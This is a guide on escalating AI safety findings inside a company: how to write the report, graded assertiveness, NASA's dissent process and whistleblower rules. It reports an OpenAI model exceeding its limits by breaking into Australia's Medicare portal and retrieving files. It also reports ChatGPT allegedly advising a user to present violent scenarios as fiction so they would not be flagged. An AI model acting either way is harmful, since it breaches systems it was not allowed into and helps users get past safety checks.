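The colleague has to run enough tests. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong medicine doses in 12 of 50 test conversations, or 24 per cent. A colleague who tries five conversations has about a one-in-four chance (0.76⁵) of seeing no wrong answer, and might tell the finder she was mistaken. With 20 conversations, that chance falls below half a per cent.

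The finder's page should cover what she observed, the evidence, whom the fault affects, how sure she is, what decision she wants and by when. If it fits on one page, a busy manager can forward it whole instead of summarising it. For the medicine doses, she might write this to her manager:

> **Subject: Chatbot is giving adult doses for small children. Can you block dose answers by 1 pm?**
>
> The live chatbot is recommending adult paracetamol doses for children under six. I asked it 50 questions this morning, and 12 answers gave doses above the limit on the packet. Priya repeated the test at 9.40 and got 11. About 20 users a day get an answer like this. I'm sure the doses are wrong, but I don't know whether anyone has followed one. Please block answers about children's doses until we have a tested repair. If that isn't your decision, who can make it? I need a name and a plan by 1 pm. Otherwise,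 I'll ask Maria to switch the feature off, and I'll copy you in. All 100 conversations are in the team's test folder.

The manager can answer this in one line. He also knows that the next step is Maria, the vice-president, so he won't be surprised if she calls. A worse message about the same fault might look like this:

> **Subject: URGENT safety issue!!**
>
> I'm extremely worried about the chatbot. It's poisoning children and the filter team doesn't seem to care. I've said for months that we launched too early. Someone needs to look into this ASAP, before it's all over the news. Happy to discuss.

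The writer may be just as right about the doses, but the manager can't tell that from the message. It includes no test results, and it claims that children have been poisoned, which she doesn't know. The filter team will read the second sentence as an accusation and start defending itself. The complaint about the launch gives the manager something to argue about instead of the doses. "Someone" doesn't identify who should act, "ASAP" doesn't set a deadline, and "happy to discuss" invites the manager to schedule a meeting when the writer needs him to block the answers.

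### Sending it, keeping a record and moving up

The finder should address the page to one person, because six recipients can each assume another is dealing with it. If she gives parallel notice, she should say what she wants from each recipient. For instance, she could ask the manager to block the answers, and the vice-president to switch the feature off if the manager hasn't blocked them by one o'clock.

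Her record can be a few lines in the issue tracker giving the time, the person, the request and the answer, quoting him where his wording matters. She should keep it on company systems. OpenAI's policy counts it as misconduct to take company documents outside its IT system, unless the law protects doing so, or to use communication channels the company hasn't approved. Forwarding test logs to a private account for safekeeping could therefore give the company grounds to investigate her.

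Anyone whose job includes talking to outside investigators should also get written instructions on what they may share and with whom. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over their handling of sensitive information. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Outsiders can't tell whether he or OpenAI is right.

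If the manager asks for more time, the finder should agree only if he says who will do what, and by when. She can accept "The on-call engineer is testing the block and will switch it on by three", since at 20 wrong answers a day the two extra hours expose one or two more users. If he says only "I need a bit longer", she should go up a tier at one o'clock, as she said she would.

When the finder escalates to the vice-president, she should forward the original page unchanged, with a line above it such as "Daniel has had this since 10 am and hasn't named a plan." She should also state a new deadline for the vice-president, because senior people don't read email any faster than others.

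### Graded assertiveness

In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. Ten people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the other crew members had either failed to grasp how serious the fuel shortage was or failed to communicate this to the captain. It recommended assertiveness training for crew who work under a captain.

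Airlines and hospitals teach *graded assertiveness*, in which a junior person uses set phrases of increasing force. TeamSTEPPS, a US government teamwork course for healthcare staff, teaches the speaker to say first that she is concerned, then that she is uncomfortable, and finally that this is a safety issue. The last statement means the team should stop and check.

An engineer could use the same steps on the phone, starting with "I'm concerned that the chatbot is giving children adult doses." If her manager says he'll look after lunch, she can say, "I'm uncomfortable leaving those answers live until then." If he still won't act, she can say, "This is a safety issue. Please block the answers now, or I'll have to call Maria." This exchange takes two minutes by phone but could take two days by email, so someone who has to write about an ongoing danger should start with the third step.

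Research on whether the training changes behaviour is mixed. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations of the wider teamwork courses that airlines and other industries developed after such accidents. It found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Assertiveness is only one part of those courses, so it may not account for much of these effects.

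Two studies of anaesthetists tested more directly whether training helps people speak up. In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (2009), Pian-Smith and colleagues put trainees through a simulated case before and after teaching them how to question a decision. The trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively after the teaching, but the study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to take a workshop either before or after a simulation. The workshop made no statistically significant difference to whether they spoke up.

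The randomised trial is the better test of a short course, and it gives reason to doubt that an afternoon's training would make an AI company's engineers bolder. The phrases are easy to use, though, and they help someone who has already decided to speak but tends to soften what she says. They work better if managers know them too, because a manager who has learned that "this is a safety issue" means "stop" is less likely to think it rude.

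### What the receiving tier owes the finder

Whoever receives a finding should first acknowledge it, so the finder knows that the time allowed for an answer has started. The acknowledgement doesn't have to include a decision and can be as short as "Got it, I'll answer by one o'clock."

The recipient should then check for a conflict of interest before forwarding the page, because otherwise she may send it to the person who caused the fault. A vice-president who promised a customer the dosing feature should say so and ask a colleague without that interest to make the decision.

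The recipient then has to make the decision or hand it to someone by name. "Daniel will decide by one, and I'll decide if he can't" is better than "The filter team will look at it" because it tells the finder whom to call. Afterwards the recipient should tell the finder what she decided and why. The reason is especially useful if she decides to do nothing, since the finder may see that it rests on a wrong fact.

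OpenAI's process for misconduct includes most of these steps and sets a target time for the acknowledgement, but its review of safety concerns is less formal. The company may contact people 30 to 45 days after some investigations close, including those into harassment or retaliation, to ask whether anyone has punished them for reporting. Its policy doesn't promise this check after someone raises a safety concern. A director could set a reminder to check in herself, and ask especially about the subtler retaliation the policy describes, such as deliberately isolating someone.

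People will escalate many findings too high, and the recipient then has to send them back down without making the finder regret writing. A vice-president might reply, "You're right about this, and Daniel's team can repair it today. I've asked him to update you by four. Come back to me if he doesn't." The finder learns which tier to use next time and knows they can still write to her. If she instead asks Daniel why his engineer is writing to her, he may take it out on the engineer.

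Staff who weren't involved also draw conclusions from how a company treats people who raise concerns. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three dismissed researchers said they feared that the company's statements about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but Global News reports that it gave few specifics. Employees who don't know what led to a dismissal may avoid anything they think could have, including making reports the company wants.

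Research outside AI suggests that a growing number of internal reports is not a sign that a company is getting worse, though a senior manager may see it that way. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) obtained more than a million reports from around a thousand American public companies that used the same provider's reporting system. They compared how heavily each company used the system with the fines and lawsuits it faced later. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer material lawsuits and to pay less in fines and settlements. In a 2018 summary for *Harvard Business Review*, they reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20 per cent lower settlements over three years.

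The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Managers who listen probably receive more reports and also run their companies better in other ways. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of harm to people who never learn what hurt them, as may happen with a chatbot's bad advice. But the results make it hard to defend a manager who wants fewer reports in order to look good.

### Fixing the fault and telling those affected

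Blocking the wrong doses protects future users, but not a parent who was told the wrong dose yesterday and plans to give it again tonight. Someone has to identify and warn the users already affected, and it will probably not be the engineer who repairs the filter. The finder should therefore ask for an owner and a date for each task, and the warning shouldn't wait for the repair.

OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal is an example of a warning that came late. In June 2026 an internal model without the usual safeguards was looking for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. It couldn't find the figures, so it got into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI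 began reviewing old training runs after the Hugging Face attack and discovered the breach in August.

The dates below come from three accounts. Information Age worked from the documents tabled in parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) mostly relays the Guardian's reporting. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) lists when OpenAI told each agency.

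| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The model gets into the Medicare service |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia and tells the Victorian health department |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
| 14 September | The agency's security chief alerts its other technology executives, and staff are working to secure the service |
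| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber defence |
| 18 September | OpenAI tells the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, whose systems its models had also accessed |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | OpenAI tells the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, as news of the Medicare breach spreads |

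OpenAI could add safeguards to its own training systems without telling anyone in Australia, but only Services Australia could close the hole in its portal. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If so, a human attacker might have found the same hole during the month that OpenAI knew about it and the agency didn't. Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

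Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI delayed partly out of a habit of treating the breach as a technical matter and partly because it wanted more of the facts first. In the email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement at the end of September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Unless OpenAI used "credentials" in two senses, it waited a month and still got an important fact wrong. It could have sent an earlier notice that described how the model got in, said that the company was still checking what the model had taken, and promised an update the next day.

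The tabled documents don't appear to show when OpenAI's security team told an executive about the breach, and there is no public date for when Sam Altman, the SAG or the SSC first heard of it. According to Bot Mutiny, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach.

Altman's silence doesn't show whether he knew, but the effect on the agency was the same either way. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay itself.

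OpenAI says it now notifies an affected organisation before it fully understands what happened. According to KBC, Kwon told the inquiry that the company had reported a later breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, and he credited real-time monitoring during training for the speed. One faster case is encouraging, but software caught that breach as it happened, so it is weaker evidence of how quickly OpenAI would now report something it found in old logs.

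### Signs that an escalation is failing

An escalation is often failing when everyone has answered politely but nobody is responsible for fixing the problem. The finder can check by asking who will be at fault if the wrong doses are still live tomorrow. If the only answer is a team, a committee or a shared inbox, she needs the name of one person. OpenAI's email to Services Australia had this weakness because it went to a shared inbox that staff checked once a day. The email offered a briefing, but the agency didn't ask for details until 12 days later.

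A missing date is just as bad a sign, because "We're prioritising this" can be true for months while the problem goes unfixed. The finder should propose a date herself, because a manager who won't name one will often reply with a different one if hers doesn't suit him.

A new meeting is the hardest sign to read. Some decisions need one, especially if two teams disagree about whose system is at fault. But a meeting called in place of a decision tends to lead to another meeting, and the chatbot keeps giving wrong doses in the meantime. The finder can accept the invitation and ask, "Who will decide on Thursday, and can we block the answers until then?" If the manager agrees to the block, Thursday may be soon enough. If he will neither block the answers nor make a decision, the commitment deadline still applies, and she should go up a tier before the meeting.

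## What to do when a tier refuses

A manager can answer by the deadline and still refuse to act. Suppose the vice-president reads the page about the wrong medicine doses and decides to leave the answers live. The engineer then has to judge whether to accept that decision.

An employee whose finding is refused can ask whether the right person decided, whether that person had the facts, and whether the reasons concerned the harm. If the answer to all three is yes, someone entitled to decide has decided against her, and disagreement alone may not justify escalating further. If any answer is no, she can usually tell from it where the finding should go next.

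| Result of the test | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong person decided | A product manager refused to restrict a model that only the vice-president can restrict | Take the finding to the vice-president |
| The right person lacked a fact | The vice-president thought the fault affected only a test version | Send her the missing fact, with a short deadline |
| The reasons had nothing to do with the harm | She said that blocking the answers would look bad before a conference | Go up one tier and quote the reason |
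| The refusal passes | She read all 50 conversations and thinks parents check the packet | Ask what evidence would change her mind, and appeal only if the danger is grave |

A manager who objects to a fix because of its downsides may still be weighing harm. Blocking every answer about children's doses would also take correct answers away from parents at night, and a vice-president who weighs that is comparing one harm with another. Refusing because of a customer demonstration on Friday has nothing to do with the harm. Refusals often involve both kinds of reason, so the engineer can ask whether the decision would be the same without the demonstration.

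### NASA's formal dissent process

Some decisions pass the test and still look dangerous to the people who opposed them. NASA's *technical authorities* manage a procedure for these cases. They are senior specialists in engineering, safety and health whose funding doesn't come from the projects they oversee. NASA created the role after the Columbia investigation recommended an independent engineering authority.

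The agency's governance handbook, published by NASA (2020) and amended in December 2023, gives a team member three choices about a decision. She can agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a *formal dissent*. To justify a formal dissent, she must judge that the decision is against NASA's interest and important enough for higher management to review promptly. The process then runs as follows:

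1. The dissenter asks NASA to record the dissent and resolve it through the formal process.
2. Both sides write down together which facts they agree on, and then each side's position, reasoning and recommendation.
3. They present their views together to the next level of management.
4. A dissenter who is unhappy with the process or the outcome can appeal to the next level, and so on up to the NASA Administrator.
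5. A manager who rejects the dissent while an appeal is pending must explain why, both to the dissenter and to the managers above.

The dissenter needs a clear rationale, and the NASA handbook rules out "vague or unyielding opposition". The director of a NASA centre can request a faster hearing at any level. The handbook was due to expire in January 2025, so NASA may have changed the details since.

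The joint document is the part most worth copying. In the medicine example, the engineer and the vice-president might agree that 12 of 50 test conversations recommended an overdose and that about 20 users a day get such an answer, but disagree about how many parents check the packet. The chief executive could then focus on that question, or ask someone to find out. Neither side can easily soften or exaggerate the facts, because the other has to agree to the wording.

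*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center uses the formal dissent process. Before anyone files a dissent, the technical authorities are supposed to look for people who disagree, help the project manager understand their reasoning, and mediate. They also watch for "churn", disagreement that drags on outside the process or after it has ended. Someone may threaten to dissent in order to delay a decision, or keep fighting after losing at a level they had considered high enough. Most often, churn occurs when the programme has accepted a risk and people keep arguing about it because nobody has filed a dissent.

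NASA's policy allows an appeal even when the right person decided with all the facts, so it is more generous than the test of a refusal. This is reasonable for a grave danger, because the higher tier hears both sides and the argument ends in a recorded decision. An engineer at an AI company can try this without a formal policy by asking, "Can we write one page together and take it to the chief executive?" She shouldn't draft it with someone who might destroy evidence. If people are already at risk, she should also ask for a temporary block before drafting starts.

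*Stifling Dissent*, by the US government watchdog POGO, finds few public cases in which a federal agency's dissent channel led to change or serious reconsideration. Some of those channels only make sure that leaders know about a dissent, whereas NASA's is meant to resolve it. Successes may also be less visible than failures, because a project that changes a design after a dissent seldom makes the news.

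### What happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account for violent content in June 2025 without telling the police.

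OpenAI accepts that it closed Van Rootselaar's account and considered alerting law enforcement. It says it decided against this because her activity did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. She then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

OpenAI has since told Canada's AI minister in a letter that its criteria now allow for users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under these criteria, it would refer the June 2025 account to the police. The threshold itself sounds much the same, since *Our commitment to community safety*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, still refers to "an imminent and credible risk". Altman apologised to the town that month. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Fortune's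 *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026).

Most of what is known about the internal argument comes from the press. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) relies on people familiar with the matter, who said that Van Rootselaar had, over several days, described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some took the scenarios as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to. The report doesn't name the leaders.

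*Mother Jones* later published what it said were her conversations. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, the magazine reported that she had discussed attacking a famous real shopping mall on her first account, and that ChatGPT advised her on the second to present violent situations as fictional to avoid another flag.

The lawsuits make stronger claims about who decided. Victims, their families and others began suing in April, and *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 more complaints filed on 2 September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The September complaints also allege that the global affairs team, which handles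 public relations and policy, overruled the investigators.

One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Chris Lehane, who leads global affairs, or someone in his chain of command made the decision, and that Altman ratified it. The legal phrase means the plaintiff believes the claim but doesn't know it first-hand. Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that politics or public relations played any part.

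No court had settled this by early December 2026. British Columbia filed a lawsuit in September (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). By November OpenAI faced 41 suits and had asked the court to dismiss them, arguing among other things that it had no duty to warn the police (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas*, 2026). The court scheduled a hearing for 17 December on OpenAI's separate request to move the litigation to British Columbia.

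On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) says the unredacted complaints are to be filed on 8 December. Outsiders can use the conversations to help judge how alarming the account looked, but not to learn who inside OpenAI made the decision.

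Documents about OpenAI's procedures may take longer to appear. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to hand over information about its policies and practices, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### What a further step could have been

If OpenAI's version of events is right, the refusal in June 2025 probably passes the test, because the people responsible for the decision applied a standard about harm. If the plaintiffs are right, the wrong people decided, and they did so to protect the company's public image. An employee who had urged a call to the police might not have known which was true. She could have asked who made the decision and which part of the threshold the user's account failed to meet.

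If she was told the danger wasn't imminent, she could have challenged the threshold itself. An employee can accept that a user's account doesn't meet the threshold and still report that the threshold would miss an attacker who never mentions a date. That is a finding about the company's process, and a different person may be responsible for acting on it. OpenAI announced this kind of change to its threshold after the attack. Public reports don't show whether anyone had proposed it before.

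The employees who disagreed could also have written up their dispute on one page, as at NASA. Both sides could presumably have agreed on what the user wrote and whether she named a place or date. They could then have explained why one side saw a threat and the other did not, and taken the page to the next tier. That might have been Kwon, who says he oversees the investigators and the legal department, or Altman if Kwon had already decided.

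An outside opinion could have helped too. OpenAI says mental health and behavioural experts now help it assess difficult cases. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, describes talks about letting Canadian experts judge whether flagged conversations warrant a call to the police.

Even if the decision stood, the employees could have asked for conditions. The company might have agreed to watch for a new account from the same person and to look at the case again if one appeared. Van Rootselaar did return with a new account, so this could have mattered more than arguing again about contacting the police. It isn't clear whether OpenAI could have recognised her at the time, though it has since said it improved its detection of repeat violators.

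An employee who phoned the RCMP on her own would have disclosed a user's private conversations without the company's permission, based on a judgment her colleagues disputed. She could have lost her job. California had not yet enacted SB 53, and even if it had, the law's protections probably would not have covered a danger of this size. A call would still have been easy to defend if a user had named a school and said the attack was tomorrow. Several days of violent scenarios were weaker grounds for acting alone, but they were enough to justify asking a more senior person to look again.

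### Hindsight and unnecessary police calls

The employees who reviewed the June 2025 conversations didn't know what the user would go on to do, which anyone reading them now does. OpenAI's lawyers say that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that in November 2025 her use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three. These are a defendant's arguments, and a person can be dangerous without naming the target.

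We also can't be sure that a call would have prevented the attack. According to The Wall Street Journal, the police had already visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. A report from OpenAI might have led them to look again or added little to what they knew.

Calling the police more often would also mean reporting more people who were never going to hurt anyone. OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 flagged accounts a year include ten people who will attack someone. If the company reports nine of those ten and wrongly reports 5 per cent of the others, the police receive about 509 reports, fewer than 2 per cent of them about a future attacker.

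A lower threshold for reporting users to the police may be acceptable if the police respond calmly and prevent some attacks. It is harder to accept if armed officers frighten people who needed a doctor, or if users in distress stop telling anyone what they are thinking. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked Altman to reassess every message flagged in the previous year. The number of extra police reports from such a review would give a better idea of what a lower threshold involves than one terrible case can.

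An employee who wants the company to report one account should say what she would do with similar accounts. If her standard would mean reporting 500 people to the police, leaders can fairly ask whether she accepts that. If she can show how this account differs from the others, she has a better argument for another review.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026 and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

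Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, and says the company dismissed him over how he communicated with the group. He says it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes this was the real reason for his dismissal. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies sharing any.

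In their joint letter, the researchers said they had followed the working norms of the time and had talked to board members and top executives about their outside contacts. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being the source of a news story about new models that are harder to monitor. They said Wang had notified an executive after accidentally clicking on a sensitive email.

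In a statement printed by The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI said a thorough investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. It said it is forgiving of good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. OpenAI gave no details of the violations, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

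The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members, SSC, SAG and Mission Advisory Council, according to The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outside ones. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. The letter also called for clear internal procedures for working with independent experts, which would make it easier to tell an authorised conversation from a breach.

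The case is weak evidence about the risk of skipping a tier inside the company, because neither side has described a researcher taking a particular finding over a manager's head after a refusal. The researchers say they were doing their jobs with senior people's knowledge, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly what they did wrong. The researchers wrote to the board's committee only after losing their jobs, so we can't tell from the letter how the committee would treat a current employee.

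Retaliation becomes a more likely explanation if OpenAI only warns other staff who handle information in the same way but don't criticise its safety work, and OpenAI's account becomes more believable if they lose their jobs too. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI treats those staff, just as they lacked a comparison in the dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo.

The dismissals show that an employee can believe an outside conversation is part of her job, and her employer can later say it lost her the company's trust. If the researchers are right about their contact with executives and the board, senior people knew about the conversations, and that didn't protect the researchers. Anyone who shares a refused finding outside the company can expect an investigator to look at which files she opened and whom she wrote to.

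### Reporting to an authority or the public

Going to an outside authority is reasonable when the highest tier has refused for reasons that fail the test, when everyone who could act has a part in the fault, or when the harm will come before the company can decide. The harm should also be serious, and the evidence should make sense to somebody who doesn't know the finder. The authority needs the power to address the harm. The police, for example, can investigate a threatened shooting, but they probably can't repair a chatbot's dose filter.

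If there is time, the finder should first ask an independent lawyer which authority to approach and what she may give it. SB 53 protects some reports to California's attorney general or a federal authority, within the same narrow limits as its protections for internal reports. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that Tumbler Ridge exposed the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Such a requirement would also help employees, who could cite it when arguing for a report.

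The European Union has clearer rules about when someone can go further and tell the public. Its Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers breaches of certain EU laws. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true, and it lets them go to an authority without telling their employer first. Someone who discloses a breach publicly generally has protection if at least one of these conditions holds:

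- She reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and no appropriate action followed within the time allowed. This is normally three months, or six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or have little prospect of success, for instance because someone might destroy evidence or the authority might be colluding with the company.

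These conditions are looser than De George's because the finder doesn't have to exhaust the company's own channels. The word "manifest" also covers dangers that are obvious but have no date, which a threshold based only on imminence can miss.

If a chatbot is giving 20 people a day the wrong medicine doses, about 1,800 more would get them while the finder waits three months for an authority to respond. The finder might therefore rely on the exception for imminent or manifest danger, but only if the fault breaches a law the Directive covers. A disagreement over whether the company should train larger models wouldn't qualify without such a breach.

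Publicity can also make a danger worse. If an OpenAI employee had published how the agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, other intruders could have used the same hole before the agency closed it. A private report to the agency or to Australia's cyber security officials would have given them a chance to close it first.

### Resigning

If the engineer resigns, the chatbot will still give the wrong doses, and one fewer person at the company will know about them. She also loses access to the test results and to the meetings where someone might reconsider. Her duty of confidentiality will usually continue, so leaving doesn't free her to publish company documents. If she intends to report the fault to an authority, she should get legal advice before she resigns.

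Resignation makes more sense when an employee disagrees with the company's direction and no longer wants to contribute to it. KJZZ reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned partly because of the Hugging Face attack, and that the researcher's warnings about AI then drew attention from lawmakers. An internal memo would probably not have reached the lawmakers. For a defect such as the wrong doses, an employee who stays can rerun the test next month and take the new results back to the person who refused.
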